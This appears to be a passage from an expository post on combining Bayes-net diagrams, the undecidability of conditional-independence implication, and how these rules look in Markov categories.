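Some pairs of diagrams are easy to combine. In one of Li's examples, the first diagram is the chain W → X → Y → Z, and in the second, Y is independent of W and X together. Both diagrams hold if and only if (W, X) is independent of (Y, Z). The Frankenstein Rule gives the same result if we take Y's incoming arrows from the second diagram and Z's from the first. In another of his examples, no single diagram expresses everything that the two diagrams imply.

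The proof that the general problem is undecidable begins by writing each independence as a diagram. This works for any statement "A is independent of B given C", even if A, B and C are sets and there are other variables. We draw every possible arrow within each set, then arrows from C to A and B, and then arrows from all three sets to the remaining variables. The only missing arrows are those between A and B, so the diagram's error is I(A;B|C). So a question about what several independences imply is also a question about what several diagrams imply.

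Li had already proved in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* (2022) that no program can answer every such question. Kühne and Yashfe independently proved the same in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (2022).

Li's construction starts from a generalization of the XOR bits. Suppose that three variables are pairwise independent, and that any two of them determine the third. They must then be uniformly distributed and have the same number of values. By combining several of these triples over seven variables, Li forces the values to behave like the elements of a group, with one variable being the sum of two others. Further independences describe functions on this group. The question of whether some equations between such functions imply another is as hard as the word problem for finite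 monoids, which earlier work had shown to be undecidable. (A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element.)

Writing each independence as its own diagram would take an unlimited number of diagrams, but the 2024 paper reduces the number to two. Li also shows how to construct two diagrams, which would be enormous, and an independence such that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't prove or disprove that the diagrams imply it.

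Every problem in NP is decidable, so Li's theorem rules out the kind of classification Kosoy had in mind, with a fixed set of basic moves and a suitable limit on how many a proof can use. It also implies that any correct set of rules that a computer can check must miss some valid inferences, even with no limit on the length of proofs. If a set missed none, we could decide whether an inference is valid by running two searches at once, one through all the proofs and one through possible counterexamples with two values per variable, then three, and so on. For each number of values, a program can determine whether a counterexample exists. One of the searches would always end, giving us an algorithm for deciding validity, which would contradict Li's theorem.

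Approximate implication between conditional independences is undecidable, just as exact implication is. *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* (Yashfe, 2025) proved that no program can decide whether a given list of numbers is a limit of the joint entropies of random variables. The undecidability of approximate implication follows from this and an earlier result by Kühne and Yashfe.

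Many restricted versions of the exact problem are still solvable. If we limit how many values each variable can have, a program can in principle always find the answer. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) notes that the problem is also solvable when every statement involves all the variables. A proof already found isn't affected, because we can check each step and add up the steps' errors.

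### The rules in category theory

Kosoy's other question was about category theory. The relevant structures are Markov categories, which represent random processes as boxes and variables as wires. We can connect boxes in sequence or side by side, and we can copy or discard wires. A Bayes net drawn this way has one box for each variable, which takes the variable's parents as inputs and sends copies of its output to the variable's children. One commenter described a Bayes net as a functor, a map that preserves this structure and assigns an actual conditional distribution to each box.

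Lorxus thought that Factorization Transfer was nearly trivial in Markov categories. Whether the Frankenstein Rule has to be an additional assumption seems to depend on which Markov categories we allow. The exact rule needs only the chain rule of probability, which requires that we can split any joint distribution into conditional ones. The basic axioms of a Markov category don't guarantee this, but many authors add it as an axiom.

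Kosoy pointed out that fewer rules might hold in the abstract setting than for ordinary probabilities. Databases have a kind of conditional independence, called an embedded multivalued dependency, that depends only on which combinations of values occur, not on how often they occur. Li notes that some inferences that are valid for these dependencies fail for probabilities, and vice versa.

The approximate rules also need a measure of error. Paolo Perrone's work on entropy adds one by equipping Markov categories with a divergence between processes. In his framework, the entropy of a random variable Y measures how far Y is from being deterministic, by comparing drawing a value once and copying it with drawing two values separately. With KL divergence, the difference is H(Y), which is also the error for two unconnected copies of Y in Wentworth and Lorell's notation.

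But a divergence in this general sense doesn't have to satisfy the chain rule that makes the errors of merged diagrams add. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, for example, doesn't split into one term for each variable. A categorical proof of the approximate Frankenstein Rule with the same bound would therefore also have to assume the chain rule for KL divergence, or something equally strong.
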